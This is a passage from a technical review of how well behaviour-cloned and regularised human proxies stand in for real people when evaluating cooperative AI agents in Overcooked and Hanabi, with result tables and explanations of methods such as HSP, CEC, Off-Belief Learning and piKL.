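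Human models with similar average rewards can differ widely in how well they handle unusual states. Knott and colleagues compared the best cloned cook for each kitchen with a planner whose settings they had fitted to human play. With the 20 test partners, the clones' average reward was 71.8 and the planners' was 77.7, but the clones passed only 21% of the tests with unusual states, while the planners passed 81%. Clones like these are the usual proxies for people in tests, so a proxy may be unable to continue a game after an agent leaves objects in odd places.

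A change in training can raise pass rates while lowering the average reward. The researchers started each training episode from a situation in a recorded human game instead of from an empty kitchen. Pass rates rose in almost every category, but the average reward stayed about the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners, so a designer who looked only at the average would have seen no reason to make this change.

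It isn't clear whether the unit tests or the average score better predicts how an agent will play with people. Knott and colleagues tried games with real people in preliminary work, but the players differed so much that only a very large sample would have given clear results. The unit tests give rare situations as much weight as common ones, and passing all of them wouldn't rule out failures that nobody thought to test. A user who mostly meets common situations might prefer the agent with the higher average, but someone deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know how it fails.

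Averages can also hide differences between the proxy and people. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found that cloned Hanabi players kept the common conventions that people share with programs but lost some rarer ones specific to people. The clones were weak players, so a better proxy might have kept more of them. Still, a proxy can play like people in most of its moves but differ in those where an agent most needs to understand a human partner.

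### Cooperation or practice with unfamiliar kitchens?

A score in Overcooked may also measure something other than the ability to coordinate. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most failures with new partners in the original game come from unfamiliar states. It reports that some agents from the 2019 experiments made no progress when a person put plates on several counters. The agents could still do every step needed to make soup, but they stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

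A simple guessing game separates this problem from a real disagreement about conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses, so Bob can always answer correctly without agreeing on anything with Alice. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the lights that his own Alice used. A Bob that had practiced with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right.

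To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play. They then trained ten more that also practiced only with copies of themselves but started from a wider range of states. These states came from games in which the ten agents played one another, with every tenth state saved as a possible starting point. The researchers repeated the collection as training went on. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, even ordinary self-play agents did well with one another. The results for the other three kitchens were:

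| Layout | Cross-play score, ordinary training | Cross-play score, varied starts | Self-play lead over cross-play, ordinary | Self-play lead over cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

The cross-play scores improved greatly, although no agent had practiced with another. This matters for proxy tests because a clumsy clone also brings an agent into states that don't arise in self-play. An agent that can keep cooking from almost any state might score well with the clone without working out what its partner intends to do. That robustness would also help it work with people, so the score would still be informative, but it wouldn't show that the agent can adapt to a person's conventions.

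The training used by Gessler and colleagues nearly closes the gap between self-play and cross-play only in the Forced Coordination layout, though they state the result more generally. The saved states used in training also came from games with the same agents that were later used as test partners, so the training covered the situations that the test was likely to produce. Designers can't collect such states from people they have never met. Knott and colleagues used recorded human games instead, and their agents' average reward with held-out human models did not improve.

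The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that familiarity with many states isn't enough for coordination. They compared CECP with CEC, which trains in self-play across many generated kitchens but without CECP's varied partners and next-state prediction. CECP scored significantly higher with people. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. CEC did well when only the goal positions were new, but when its partners were new too, it earned only about half as much as CECP. Although CEC had trained on many goal positions, it had still formed conventions about which goal to choose.

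OvercookedV2 also introduces a new version of the game, in which familiarity with more states doesn't solve the problem. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. In one of these layouts, the cooks have no direct way to share the recipe and must use the result of each delivery to agree on signals. Agents trained with varied starting states averaged 161 points there in self-play and −55 in cross-play, where misunderstandings led to wrong deliveries that lost points. In their main experiments, Gessler and colleagues paired agents only with other agents, so the results don't show whether people would have the same trouble.

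### What a proxy can still catch

A proxy can still be useful, particularly if the agent has never trained with it. Low scores are often easier to interpret than high ones. If one agent scores 150 with a proxy and another scores 10, the proxy can evidently cook, and the designer can replay a few of the second agent's games to find out what went wrong. An agent that waits beside an empty pot while holding an onion will probably do the same with people. If the proxy stopped moving instead, the agent may not have caused the low score.

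Liang and colleagues tested two versions of GAMMA HA with people in an early trial, though they now label its scores outdated. For the first version, they adjusted the entire generative model to a small set of human recordings. For the second, they adjusted only the part that predicts actions. The first version scored 92 in Counter Circuit but 34 in Multi-strategy Counter, where the second scored 104. The first version had also done poorly with simulated partners, so a designer could have spotted the problem without recruiting anyone.

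This kind of check works best for large failures. A designer with 50 versions of an agent can use a proxy to discard those that stand still, block the serving counter or never finish a soup. If several of the remaining versions have similar scores, the top one may score highest only because its habits best suit the proxy.

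## What people do that a fixed model does not

People notice an agent's habits and adjust their play from one game to the next, while a behavior-cloned partner chooses actions with the same probabilities in its hundredth game as in its first. People also differ from one another in ways that a single model averages together, and they form opinions of their partner. Any of these differences can make an agent's score with the model a wrong or incomplete measure of how it would do with people, even if the model predicts recorded human actions well.

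### People learn an agent's habits

Suppose an agent always walks clockwise around Coordination Ring and never gives way. A cloned cook that often walks the other way collides with it 12 times in every game. If each collision wastes ten timesteps, each worth about half a point, the team loses about 60 points per game. A person also runs into the agent at first, but starts walking clockwise after three collisions, so the team loses about 15 points in the first game and perhaps none in the second. The proxy score is then about 45 points too low for the person's first game and perhaps 60 points too low for later ones.

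A more flexible agent that steps aside might collide once with either partner and lose 5 points. It would then lead the rigid agent by 55 points with the proxy but by only 10 in a person's first game. This would explain why the BC-trained agent's advantage in 2019 was smaller with people than with the proxy. It also means that an agent's score with people depends on how much they have practiced with it.

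Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, found signs of such practice. In Hanabi, two players build five stacks of cards in order, for at most 25 points. Each player sees only the partner's cards, and the rules limit the hints they can give. Twenty-nine people each played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with a program trained with Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

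Neither program changed during the trial, but scores rose from the first set of games to the second (p = .009) and, less clearly, from game to game within a set (p = .06). The researchers attribute both increases to people learning. People played the second set with a different program, so the increase between sets can't come from learning one partner's habits. They may have become better at Hanabi, at using the interface or at playing with programs in general.

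People can adapt to an agent without scoring more. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a study in which people played Overcooked repeatedly with a self-play agent. The people took over more of the deliveries, but the team's score stayed flat, while pairs of people improved. The paper presents the study as a demonstration of its software, not as a definitive experiment. In the Hanabi trial, some participants became so frustrated with the Other-Play agent that they gave up on working with it. A fixed proxy can't change its behavior in this way, so testing with one could also overstate an agent's score.

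The length of the games affects how much adaptation a trial can detect. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses games of 2,400 timesteps, or four minutes, instead of the more common 400 or 600, partly to give the team time to adapt. A one-minute game may end when a person has only just worked out what the agent does.

If the agent adapts too, it is harder to tell how much each partner has learned. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), people played ten 40-second games in Counter Circuit, two with each adaptive agent. Only two of the agents reached a score of 20, or one soup, in the second game. The person had also practiced by then, so an improvement with any one agent doesn't show that the agent adapted well. Comparing the agents is more informative, because people had similar practice with all of them.

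### Memory within a game

An agent can seem to learn without changing its rule for choosing actions. One participant in the trial by Liang and colleagues wrote that an agent "learned about my behavior" after it began placing onions on the counter as the participant did. The agent's training had already ended, but it could still respond to earlier events in the game, or simply to the onions on the counter.

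A policy with memory has the form π(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is its action at timestep t and hₜ is everything that has happened so far in the current game. The same history always leads to the same action probabilities. For a person, the policy is πₖ(aₜ | hₜ), where k is the number of the game, because experience from earlier games changes how they respond to the same history. A proxy with memory of the current game could stop colliding with the clockwise agent after three collisions, but if its memory is cleared between games, it will collide three times in every later game too.

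Training with a partner that never adapts also limits what an agent can learn. Suppose two cooks can either carry onions around a counter, which earns 6 points per round, or pass them across it, which earns 10. They earn nothing in a round if they choose different methods. A cloned cook always carries, so the agent's best response is to carry too, which earns 60 points in ten rounds. An agent that waits at the counter for its partner to pass onions earns nothing.

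A person might also start by carrying but switch to passing after two failed rounds. The waiting agent would then earn nothing in the first two rounds and 10 points in each of the other eight, for a total of 80. An agent that trains with the clone can't discover this, because waiting never earns a reward in training. A test with the same clone would also give waiting a score of zero, even though it is the better strategy.

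### One model for many people

Even a proxy that matches people's average behavior exactly may not resemble any one person. Suppose half of people always fetch onions and the other half always deliver soup. A single model that is fitted to all of them and has no memory of the current game picks each job half the time. The team scores 1 point in each round that the agent and its partner choose different jobs.

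One agent starts with a random job and then takes whichever job its partner did not do in the previous round. A real person keeps the same job, so the agent can be wrong only in the first of the ten rounds. The averaged model switches jobs at random, so the agent can't predict the model's next job from its last. Another agent always fetches onions, which is the right choice in every round with half of the people and in none with the rest.

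| Agent | Average score in ten rounds with people | Average score with the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the job its partner left | 9.5 | 5 |
| Always fetches onions | 5 | 5 |

An agent tested with the averaged model gains nothing by adapting to the individual. The model predicts the first round as well as any model could without knowing who is playing. After that, the person's choice is certain, but the model still gives it a probability of only one half. The model therefore fails the condition for the coupling error bound, which requires accurate predictions whatever has already happened in the game.

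*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) introduces HSP, an agent developed for partners with different preferences. The paper's example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion and tomato soup earn the same reward but tomatoes take longer to fetch. All of FCP's training partners learned to cook only onion soup. When the FCP agent meets someone who prefers tomatoes, it adds onions to that person's pot and makes the soup worthless.

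Like the ZSC-Eval partners, each of HSP's preference-driven training partners follows a hidden reward for game events, though some of the HSP partners lack the ordinary reward for soup. Yu and colleagues trained 36 of them in each kitchen and kept 18 that differed in how often the events happened. They added 18 partners that pursued only the ordinary reward, then trained an agent with memory to work with the whole group.

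The HSP paper also proves that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward. Given the partner's action probabilities and the agent's best response to them, the proof constructs a reward under which the partner's probabilities are optimal, if the partner also gets a bonus for acting randomly. The result covers only people who play consistently and do not adapt. It also does not show that the few events used in HSP are enough to describe a real person's preferences.

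The researchers compared HSP with FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, which trains with partners chosen to play in different ways. They used the cloned cooks from 2019, scripted partners with strong habits, and people. Some of the average scores were:

| Layout | Partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |
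| Counter Circuit | Script that keeps putting onions on counters | 64 | 89 | 82 | 108 |
| Distant Tomato | Script that puts only tomatoes in the pot | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Many Orders | People | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

For the human trial, Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first explored the four agents freely and ranked them, then played 24 games for the highest score they could get. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored about 155 points with people and MEP about 134, a lead of roughly one soup. With the proxy, MEP had scored slightly higher than HSP, 110 to 107. Both agents scored higher with people than with the proxy, HSP by about 48 points and MEP by about 24.

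These differences are rough estimates of the gap between the proxy and people, because the researchers slowed the agents down for the human games, the volunteers had already practiced with them, and there were only 12 people per kitchen. But the larger trial by Wang and colleagues, which had different participants, points to the same error. People also scored higher with HSP than with MEP in this kitchen, while the ranking with the proxy was the reverse.

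Part of the reason may be that the proxies play in fewer ways than people do. Yu and colleagues calculated what share of the onions each player put in the pots and what share of the soups each player delivered. The proxies covered only a narrow part of the human range. When playing with people, HSP also passed onions across the counter more often than the other agents did. A test with a proxy can show the benefit of this skill only if the proxy uses those onions.

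The cloned cooks couldn't test the agents in Distant Tomato because they work only in kitchens where onions are the sole ingredient. People there differed in which soup they preferred. When people cooked onions, all four agents scored between 325 and 344. Only HSP ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already had some in it, about 1.4 times per game. Testing only with partners who cook onions would have missed this difference.

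People also differ in skill, which FCP and ZSC-Eval try to cover with partly trained agents. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, found that partly trained self-play agents don't represent human skill levels in Overcooked. The agents learn differently from people, and a partly trained one acts very differently from a less skilled person. One likely reason is that a beginner knows from the instructions that soup has to reach the serving counter, while a partly trained network may not have learned this step.

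Partly trained agents can still be useful in training, even though they imitate beginners poorly. FCP did better with people when it had practiced with these agents. Testing is more demanding than training because an agent's scores with a test partner have to match its scores with people. An agent might score badly with a partly trained partner that wanders around the kitchen, yet work well with a beginner who is just slow.

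### When people prefer the lower-scoring agent

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that people can prefer an agent they score lower with. They introduced CEC, which trains with copies of itself in many generated kitchens. Eighty people, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit, played with CEC, with a version of CEC that had extra training in the test kitchen, and with several other agents. After each game, they answered seven questions about their partner.

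E3T had the highest score, followed by the two CEC agents, then FCP and ordinary self-play. But people rated both CEC agents above E3T, and the difference was significant for the version with extra training (p < .01). They found CEC the most enjoyable partner, the least frustrating and the best at adapting to them. The answers to the seven questions were closely related, so they probably reflect one overall opinion more than seven separate ones.

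CEC also had the fewest collisions with people. Jha and colleagues think adapting to a person can lower its reward when that person uses an inefficient strategy, whereas E3T may be geared more toward the score. They didn't test this by varying how much an agent adapts, but it fits both the collisions and the ratings. An accurate proxy for scores would have ranked E3T first, but someone choosing an agent for a household robot might reasonably choose CEC.

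In the 2021 Hanabi trial by Siu and colleagues, participants played with both SmartBot and the Other-Play agent and favored SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding and ability, even though the two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = .71). Participants were split on which agent demanded more mental effort. Some reported little effort with the Other-Play agent because they had stopped trying to work with it, so a low effort rating isn't always a good sign.

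Three people reached 24 out of 25 points in at least one game with the Other-Play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. More experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. An average rating can therefore hide differences between people, as an average action can.

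The trial found no clear difference between the two agents' scores, but with 29 participants it can't show that they were equally good. It also doesn't show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people and found some learned ones among the best rated. The correlation between an agent's score with people and its teamwork rating was 0.35. Excluding an agent that played at random, it was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

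### Would a richer proxy solve this?

A proxy could have memory, imitate several types of people or predict ratings. Each addition would answer part of the objection, but would need its own data and its own test against people.

To imitate how people learn across games, a proxy would need recordings of the same people playing repeatedly with agents, including rigid ones. The 2019 recordings show only people playing with other people, who can give way to each other. In the trials by Yu and colleagues and by Siu and colleagues, people played repeated games with agents, but neither team used those games to build a proxy that learns.

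The evidence for modeling varied partners is stronger. GAMMA HA scored highly with people, which supports using varied human models in training. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* fits individuals by adapting a model to each new partner in the 2019 recordings, using about 1,000 of that person's actions. It reports a loss for predicting actions, which doesn't show whether a set of such models would rank agents as people do. Checking whether the models reproduce the spread of human play as well as the average, for example in how many soups each player delivers, would be a useful first step.

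Predicting how people will rate an agent's teamwork has proved difficult even in Hanabi, where players can communicate only through the game. In their 2025 trial, Siu and colleagues compared these ratings with measures from games between programs and found correlations that were at best moderate. Excluding the random agent, the strongest was 0.33, for a measure of how closely the partners' actions were coordinated. An agent's average score with a mixed group of other programs had almost no correlation with its rating (0.05).

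Specific mistakes may be more useful to a designer. When an agent discarded a card it should have known it could play, people often marked the move as questionable. Siu and colleagues estimate that agents making this mistake in an additional 1% of their moves are rated 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, none made it in more than about 0.5% of moves, so the estimate goes beyond the range they observed. The correlations also come from only eight agents, and a useful predictor would have to work for agents that weren't used to find it.

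Better questionnaires would give a predictor of people's ratings a clearer target. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops rating scales for cooperation with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Each of the 94 rated all three partners, so a predictor could be tested on individual preferences as well as each agent's average rating.

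## Stronger human proxies in the card game Hanabi

The Overcooked proxies learned from about a dozen games per kitchen, so a lack of data could explain many of their errors. Researchers have far more recordings of people playing Hanabi. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues cloned human players from 147,621 online games, then used reinforcement learning to correct the clones' worst weakness. The resulting proxies play much better than the clones and predict human moves almost as well. But nobody seems to have tested whether an agent that scores 21 with these proxies also scores about 21 with people.

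### What a hint means

Hanabi's 50 cards come in five colors, with ranks from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one color or rank in a partner's hand. Discarding a card restores one token. The game ends the third time the team plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack. In the challenge, the team then scores 0, regardless of the points it had already collected.

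Hints are too scarce to describe every card fully, so experienced players give them extra meaning by convention. If two partners agree to reveal a card's color only when it can be played, "green" also means "play this card now". In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often each played card would fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In games between people, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than calculated. An agent's score with a proxy therefore depends heavily on whether the proxy gives and reads hints as people do.

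### Cloning followed by practice

The recordings come from Hanab Live, a website for Hanabi players, and include 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues used them to build four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each began as a behavior-cloned network with memory of the current game. The researchers kept the version of each clone that scored highest when playing with copies of itself.

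The clones often made three mistakes and scored 0, probably because they played badly in unfamiliar situations. The researchers therefore had them practice with copies of themselves, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. The training minimizes this loss:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_θ)

Here π_BC is the fixed original clone, and π_θ is the proxy being trained. L_IPPO is the loss for independent proximal policy optimization, a version of PPO in which each player learns from what it can see and treats the other players as part of the game. Reducing this loss pushes the proxy toward actions that earn more points. The weight λ balances points against similarity to the clone, and was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the final proxies.

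D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy has moved from the clone. For a game history h, it is:

D_KL = Σ π_BC(a | h) · log [π_BC(a | h) / π_θ(a | h)]

The sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability. Adding new actions raises the divergence less than dropping old ones. If the proxy moves 10% of its probability to an action that the clone never takes, the divergence is 0.11. If the clone takes an action 10% of the time and the proxy takes it only 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. The proxies should therefore keep most of the clone's habits, but they may add a few that people don't have.

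The practice almost eliminated lost games:

| Proxy | Average score: clone | Average score: proxy | Zero-score games: clone | Zero-score games: proxy | Average of other games: clone | Average of other games: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 19.6 | 22.6 | 11.4% | 0.10% | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 23.0 | 17.7% | 0.04% | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Three players, first | 5.2 | 20.9 | 75.8% | 0.34% | 21.4 | 21.0 |
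| Three players, second | 7.3 | 21.2 | 66.0% | 0.20% | 21.5 | 21.3 |

The last two columns, calculated from the others, show that the clones scored about as well as the proxies in games where they avoided a third mistake. Nearly all of the proxies' improvement over the clones comes from no longer losing games. This makes the proxies much more useful as test partners, because a partner that scores 0 in two-thirds of its games would hide most differences between agents.

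However, the proxies may now lose too rarely. The two-player recordings average 23.1 points. Their lowest score is 1, so they apparently include no games that ended with a third mistake. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* examined a separate sample of 425 games from the same site after removing known bots. Those games averaged 18.5 points, and about one in five scored below 13. In a test with these proxies, an agent would gain little from being good at helping a struggling partner.

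Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a series of two-player policies from another clone, changing only the penalty's weight, and had each play 5,000 games with a copy of itself:

| Weight λ | Human actions predicted correctly | Zero-score games | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 0 | 247 |
| 0.13 | 61% | 0 | 1,599 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 113 | 1,166 |

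The clone predicted 67% of human actions correctly. Without the penalty, training produced a reliable player that no longer played like a person and coordinated poorly with the clone. With a penalty weight of 0.30, the policy lost almost no games and predicted human actions nearly as well as the clone did. So a proxy can become much stronger without losing much accuracy if the penalty is large enough.

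### Do the proxies play like people?

The researchers tested the final proxies for human likeness in several ways. They first paired the proxies with the clones, expecting good scores if the proxies still followed the same conventions. These mixed teams scored much higher than teams of clones alone. In one three-player test, a clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies.

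This shows that the practice didn't replace the clones' conventions with incompatible ones. But each proxy started as a clone and was penalized for departing from it, so the test can't reveal errors that the clones already had. An agent can also work well with humanlike partners without playing like a person. One agent, trained as a best response to a clone of the whole dataset, scored 22.59 with the two-player proxies, about the same as the proxies' own average of 22.76. But its loss for predicting human actions was 5.00, compared with 0.54 for the proxies.

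Predicting actions in recorded games is a more direct test. The proxies' most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time with two players and 43% or 44% of the time with three, about 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones' figures. Several actions are often reasonable in Hanabi, so the researchers also checked whether the person's action was among the several that the proxy rated most likely. With two players, it was among the top four 95% of the time. With three, it was among the top six about 87% of the time.

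These are good results for a game with so many choices, but they guarantee little about scores. A two-player game lasts about 66 turns, half of them the proxy's. By the coupling bound used earlier for Overcooked, guaranteeing a score error of at most 1 point would require the proxy to differ from people in no more than about one move in 800. The proxies' loss is at least 0.05 higher than the clones', and therefore at least 0.05 higher than a perfect model's. An excess of 0.05 allows a proxy to differ from people in up to 16% of moves on average. The real score error may be much smaller than the bound allows, but the prediction test can't show that.

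The researchers also compared human games with games the proxies played with copies of themselves, using two statistics. One is how much a player knows about the cards it plays, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (both color and rank). The other is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available.

| Players | Source | Knowledge of played cards | Share of possible turns with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
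| Two | People | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two | Proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| Three | People | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three | Proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

Averages like these can fail to show that a proxy lacks a convention. Hanab Live players use a convention called a finesse, in which a hint about one card signals that a player should play a different card that no hint has touched. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* found that only about 2% of plays in the games released with the challenge come right after a hint about another card, which is when a finesse occurs. Even if a proxy handled all of these plays differently, its average knowledge of played cards would change by no more than about 0.02, the same size as the differences in the table.

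The small clones in that study failed at such plays. After a color hint about another card, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal meaning, while the clones' plays failed about 6 points more often. Those clones learned from 1,700 games, while the challenge's proxies learned from more than 100,000. Nobody has measured the proxies in the same way. They may have learned the finesse from the additional games, although practice with copies of themselves could also have changed how they use it.

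Dizdarević and colleagues also went through one proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the players' conventions. Many of the other moves looked like a human confusing two conventions. But the same player failed three times in a row to play a blue 3 that a hint had marked as playable. It's hard to tell whether 88% is typical without a matching count for human games.

None of these tests compares an agent's score when playing with the proxies to its score when playing with people. The researchers leave direct play with people to future work, and no team appears to have published such a trial by October 2026. The researchers suggest having people play with the proxies and with other people, then comparing their experiences and performance. That would show whether the proxies are convincing partners, but checking whether they rank agents correctly would also require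 pairing several of the tested agents with people.

Fukushima and colleagues analyzed 2,040 games between 228 people and three programs, and their data could provide a first check of the proxies. The cards people played carried about the same literal risk with all three programs, yet their plays failed 14% of the time with one program and 34% with another. Researchers could pair the proxies with the same programs and see whether their failure rate changes in the same way. The comparison would be imperfect because two participants made more than half of the human plays and the participants came from outside the Hanab Live recordings.

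### A hidden test partner

An agent can learn to exploit a proxy that it trains with, so Dizdarević and colleagues keep the four networks on their own server. To test an agent, a team registers the experiment in advance and receives a private key for one evaluation of 1,000 two-player and 1,000 three-player games. The interface sends the agent only what a player at the table could see. The results go on a public leaderboard. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human actions in unreleased games.

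The limit makes it impractical to train with the proxies, because reinforcement learning usually needs millions of games or more. Registration and the single run also discourage a team from testing 50 versions and reporting the best one. But with enough teams, the top leaderboard score can still be partly luck.

One thousand games are enough to detect fairly small differences. A best response to a cloned model scored 19.41 with two players, and the leading agent scored 21.04. Even if the scores were as spread out as those averages allow, chance in the games would rarely account for a difference of more than about 0.9 points. This calculation covers only the agents tested, and training the same methods again might give different results.

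The proxies are hidden, but designers can still learn what type of player they imitate. The researchers released 3,079 games from the same dataset, so a designer can clone those players and train an agent with the clone. This is a legitimate use of the data, but as with the split recordings in Overcooked, the test can't reveal errors that the clone shares with the proxies. Hiding the proxies also makes it harder for outsiders to examine them, for example to find out whether they understand a finesse.

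### Off-Belief Learning and the leaderboard

These were the average scores when Dizdarević and colleagues introduced the challenge in 2025:

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | Full dataset | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
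| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved with penalized practice | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The two agents trained as best responses to a clone differ by 3.2 points with two players and 6.9 with three, mainly because one trained with a much better clone, made from the full dataset. This is close to the comparison with the gold standard in Overcooked, except that the better model there was an exact copy of the proxies. The results show how much additional recordings help an agent score well with the proxies. The method used to train the proxies also worked much less well with only the released games.

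Off-Belief Learning (OBL) had the highest two-player score among the agents that didn't have access to the full dataset, and it used no human games at all. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, designed it to prevent agents from developing arbitrary conventions. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if its partners had followed a fixed policy π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of a position is then:

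V(h) = E[V^π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from B_π₀(h)

Here h is what the player has seen and τ is a complete game history, including the hidden cards. B_π₀(h) gives the probability of each possible τ if everyone had followed π₀. V^π₁(τ) is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from that point on.

At level 1, π₀ picks actions at random. A random player is as likely to point out a useless green card as a playable one, so "green" means only that the card is green. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because training assumes its partners will act sensibly on them later. Agents trained this way score an average of 20.92 when playing with one another, without any conventions.

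At level 2, the agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 player had taken them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. A level 1 player tends to give useful information, so a level 2 agent can infer more from a hint than its literal content. In theory, each level has only one solution, so agents trained separately should end up playing the same way instead of inventing different conventions.

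Some of the resulting habits resemble human ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* found that level 5 agents often play a card as soon as a partner reveals its color. Based on the literal information alone, those plays would fail 41% of the time, but they fail only 0.8% of the time. Relative to that literal risk, people do almost exactly as well in the same situation. This shared habit may explain much of OBL's high score with the proxies. Unlike people, level 5 agents hardly ever use anything like a finesse. If the proxies have lost that convention too, OBL could score higher with them than with the players they imitate.

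One of the leaderboard's comparisons, between Other-Play and self-play agents, has also been made with people. In an earlier test of Other-Play, Hu and colleagues had people who knew Hanabi but weren't experts play with an Other-Play agent and another bot. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Other-Play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did. They also scored higher with the hidden proxies, in both two-player and three-player games. However, the agents weren't identical across the two tests, and in the earlier one teams kept their points after a third mistake. This ranking is also one of the easier ones to get right, since Other-Play was meant to fix self-play's problems with new partners.

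### The same agent with a clone and with people

Nobody tested the Overcooked gold standard with people in 2019, but a later Hanabi study did test an agent of that kind. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) cloned players from about 235,000 games on another website, Board Game Arena. They then trained a best response to the clone. This agent scored 23.19 when paired with the same clone, a partner for which its training model was exact.

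The researchers then recruited 56 people with different levels of skill. Each played one game with this agent, one with another agent and one with a human expert, in random order and without being told which partner was which. The best response scored 16.73 with people, so its gap to people was about 6.5 points on a 25-point scale. Given the uncertainty in the human average, the true gap is probably between 4 and 9 points.

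The clone predicted 63.6% of human actions, almost the same as the challenge's two-player proxies. A proxy with similar accuracy could therefore still leave a large gap between an agent's results with the proxy and its results with people. But the accuracy figures come from different players, and a best response to a clone is especially likely to have learned the clone's quirks. An agent that had never played with the clone might have had a smaller gap.

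A difference in skill probably explains part of the gap. The recorded games averaged 15.88 points, but the clone averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. It scored higher because it always chose its most probable action, which avoided many of the slips people make. The people in the trial also included beginners and two newcomers.

Hu and colleagues compared the best response with piKL3, an agent that stays close to human play while searching for better moves. The search chooses actions with probabilities given by:

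P(a) ∝ π_BC(a | h) · exp[Q(a) / λ]

Q(a) is the search's estimate of the points the team will earn after action a, and λ again controls how closely the player follows the clone. Suppose the clone assigns a probability of 0.6 to giving a hint and 0.1 to playing a card, but Q is 2 points higher for playing the card. With λ at 10, the player is about five times as likely to give the hint as to play the card, but with λ at 1, it is slightly more likely to play the card.

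The researchers used different values of λ to imitate players of different strengths, then trained an agent as a best response to all of these imitated players, with a small penalty for actions a human would be unlikely to take. During games, the agent searches ahead to avoid severe errors. It scored 17.18 with the 56 people, too close to the other agent's 16.73 to show a difference.

In another trial, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the best response (p = .097). The best response thus scored about 2 points lower with these experts than with the human model, compared with 6.5 points lower with the mixed group. The experts may have been better partners from the start, but they also knew which agent they were playing with and had time to learn its habits.

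Hu and colleagues also mention that earlier agents trained without human data, including OBL, scored around 16 with a similar, slightly stronger clone. That is about 7 points less than the best response scored with its own clone. With the hidden proxies, OBL leads the best response trained on the released games by 1.6 points but trails the one trained on the full dataset by 1.5. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how closely the designer's human model resembles the test proxy. The tests with clones don't show which method people would do better with, and neither of the 2022 trials with people included OBL.

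### Players who share a system

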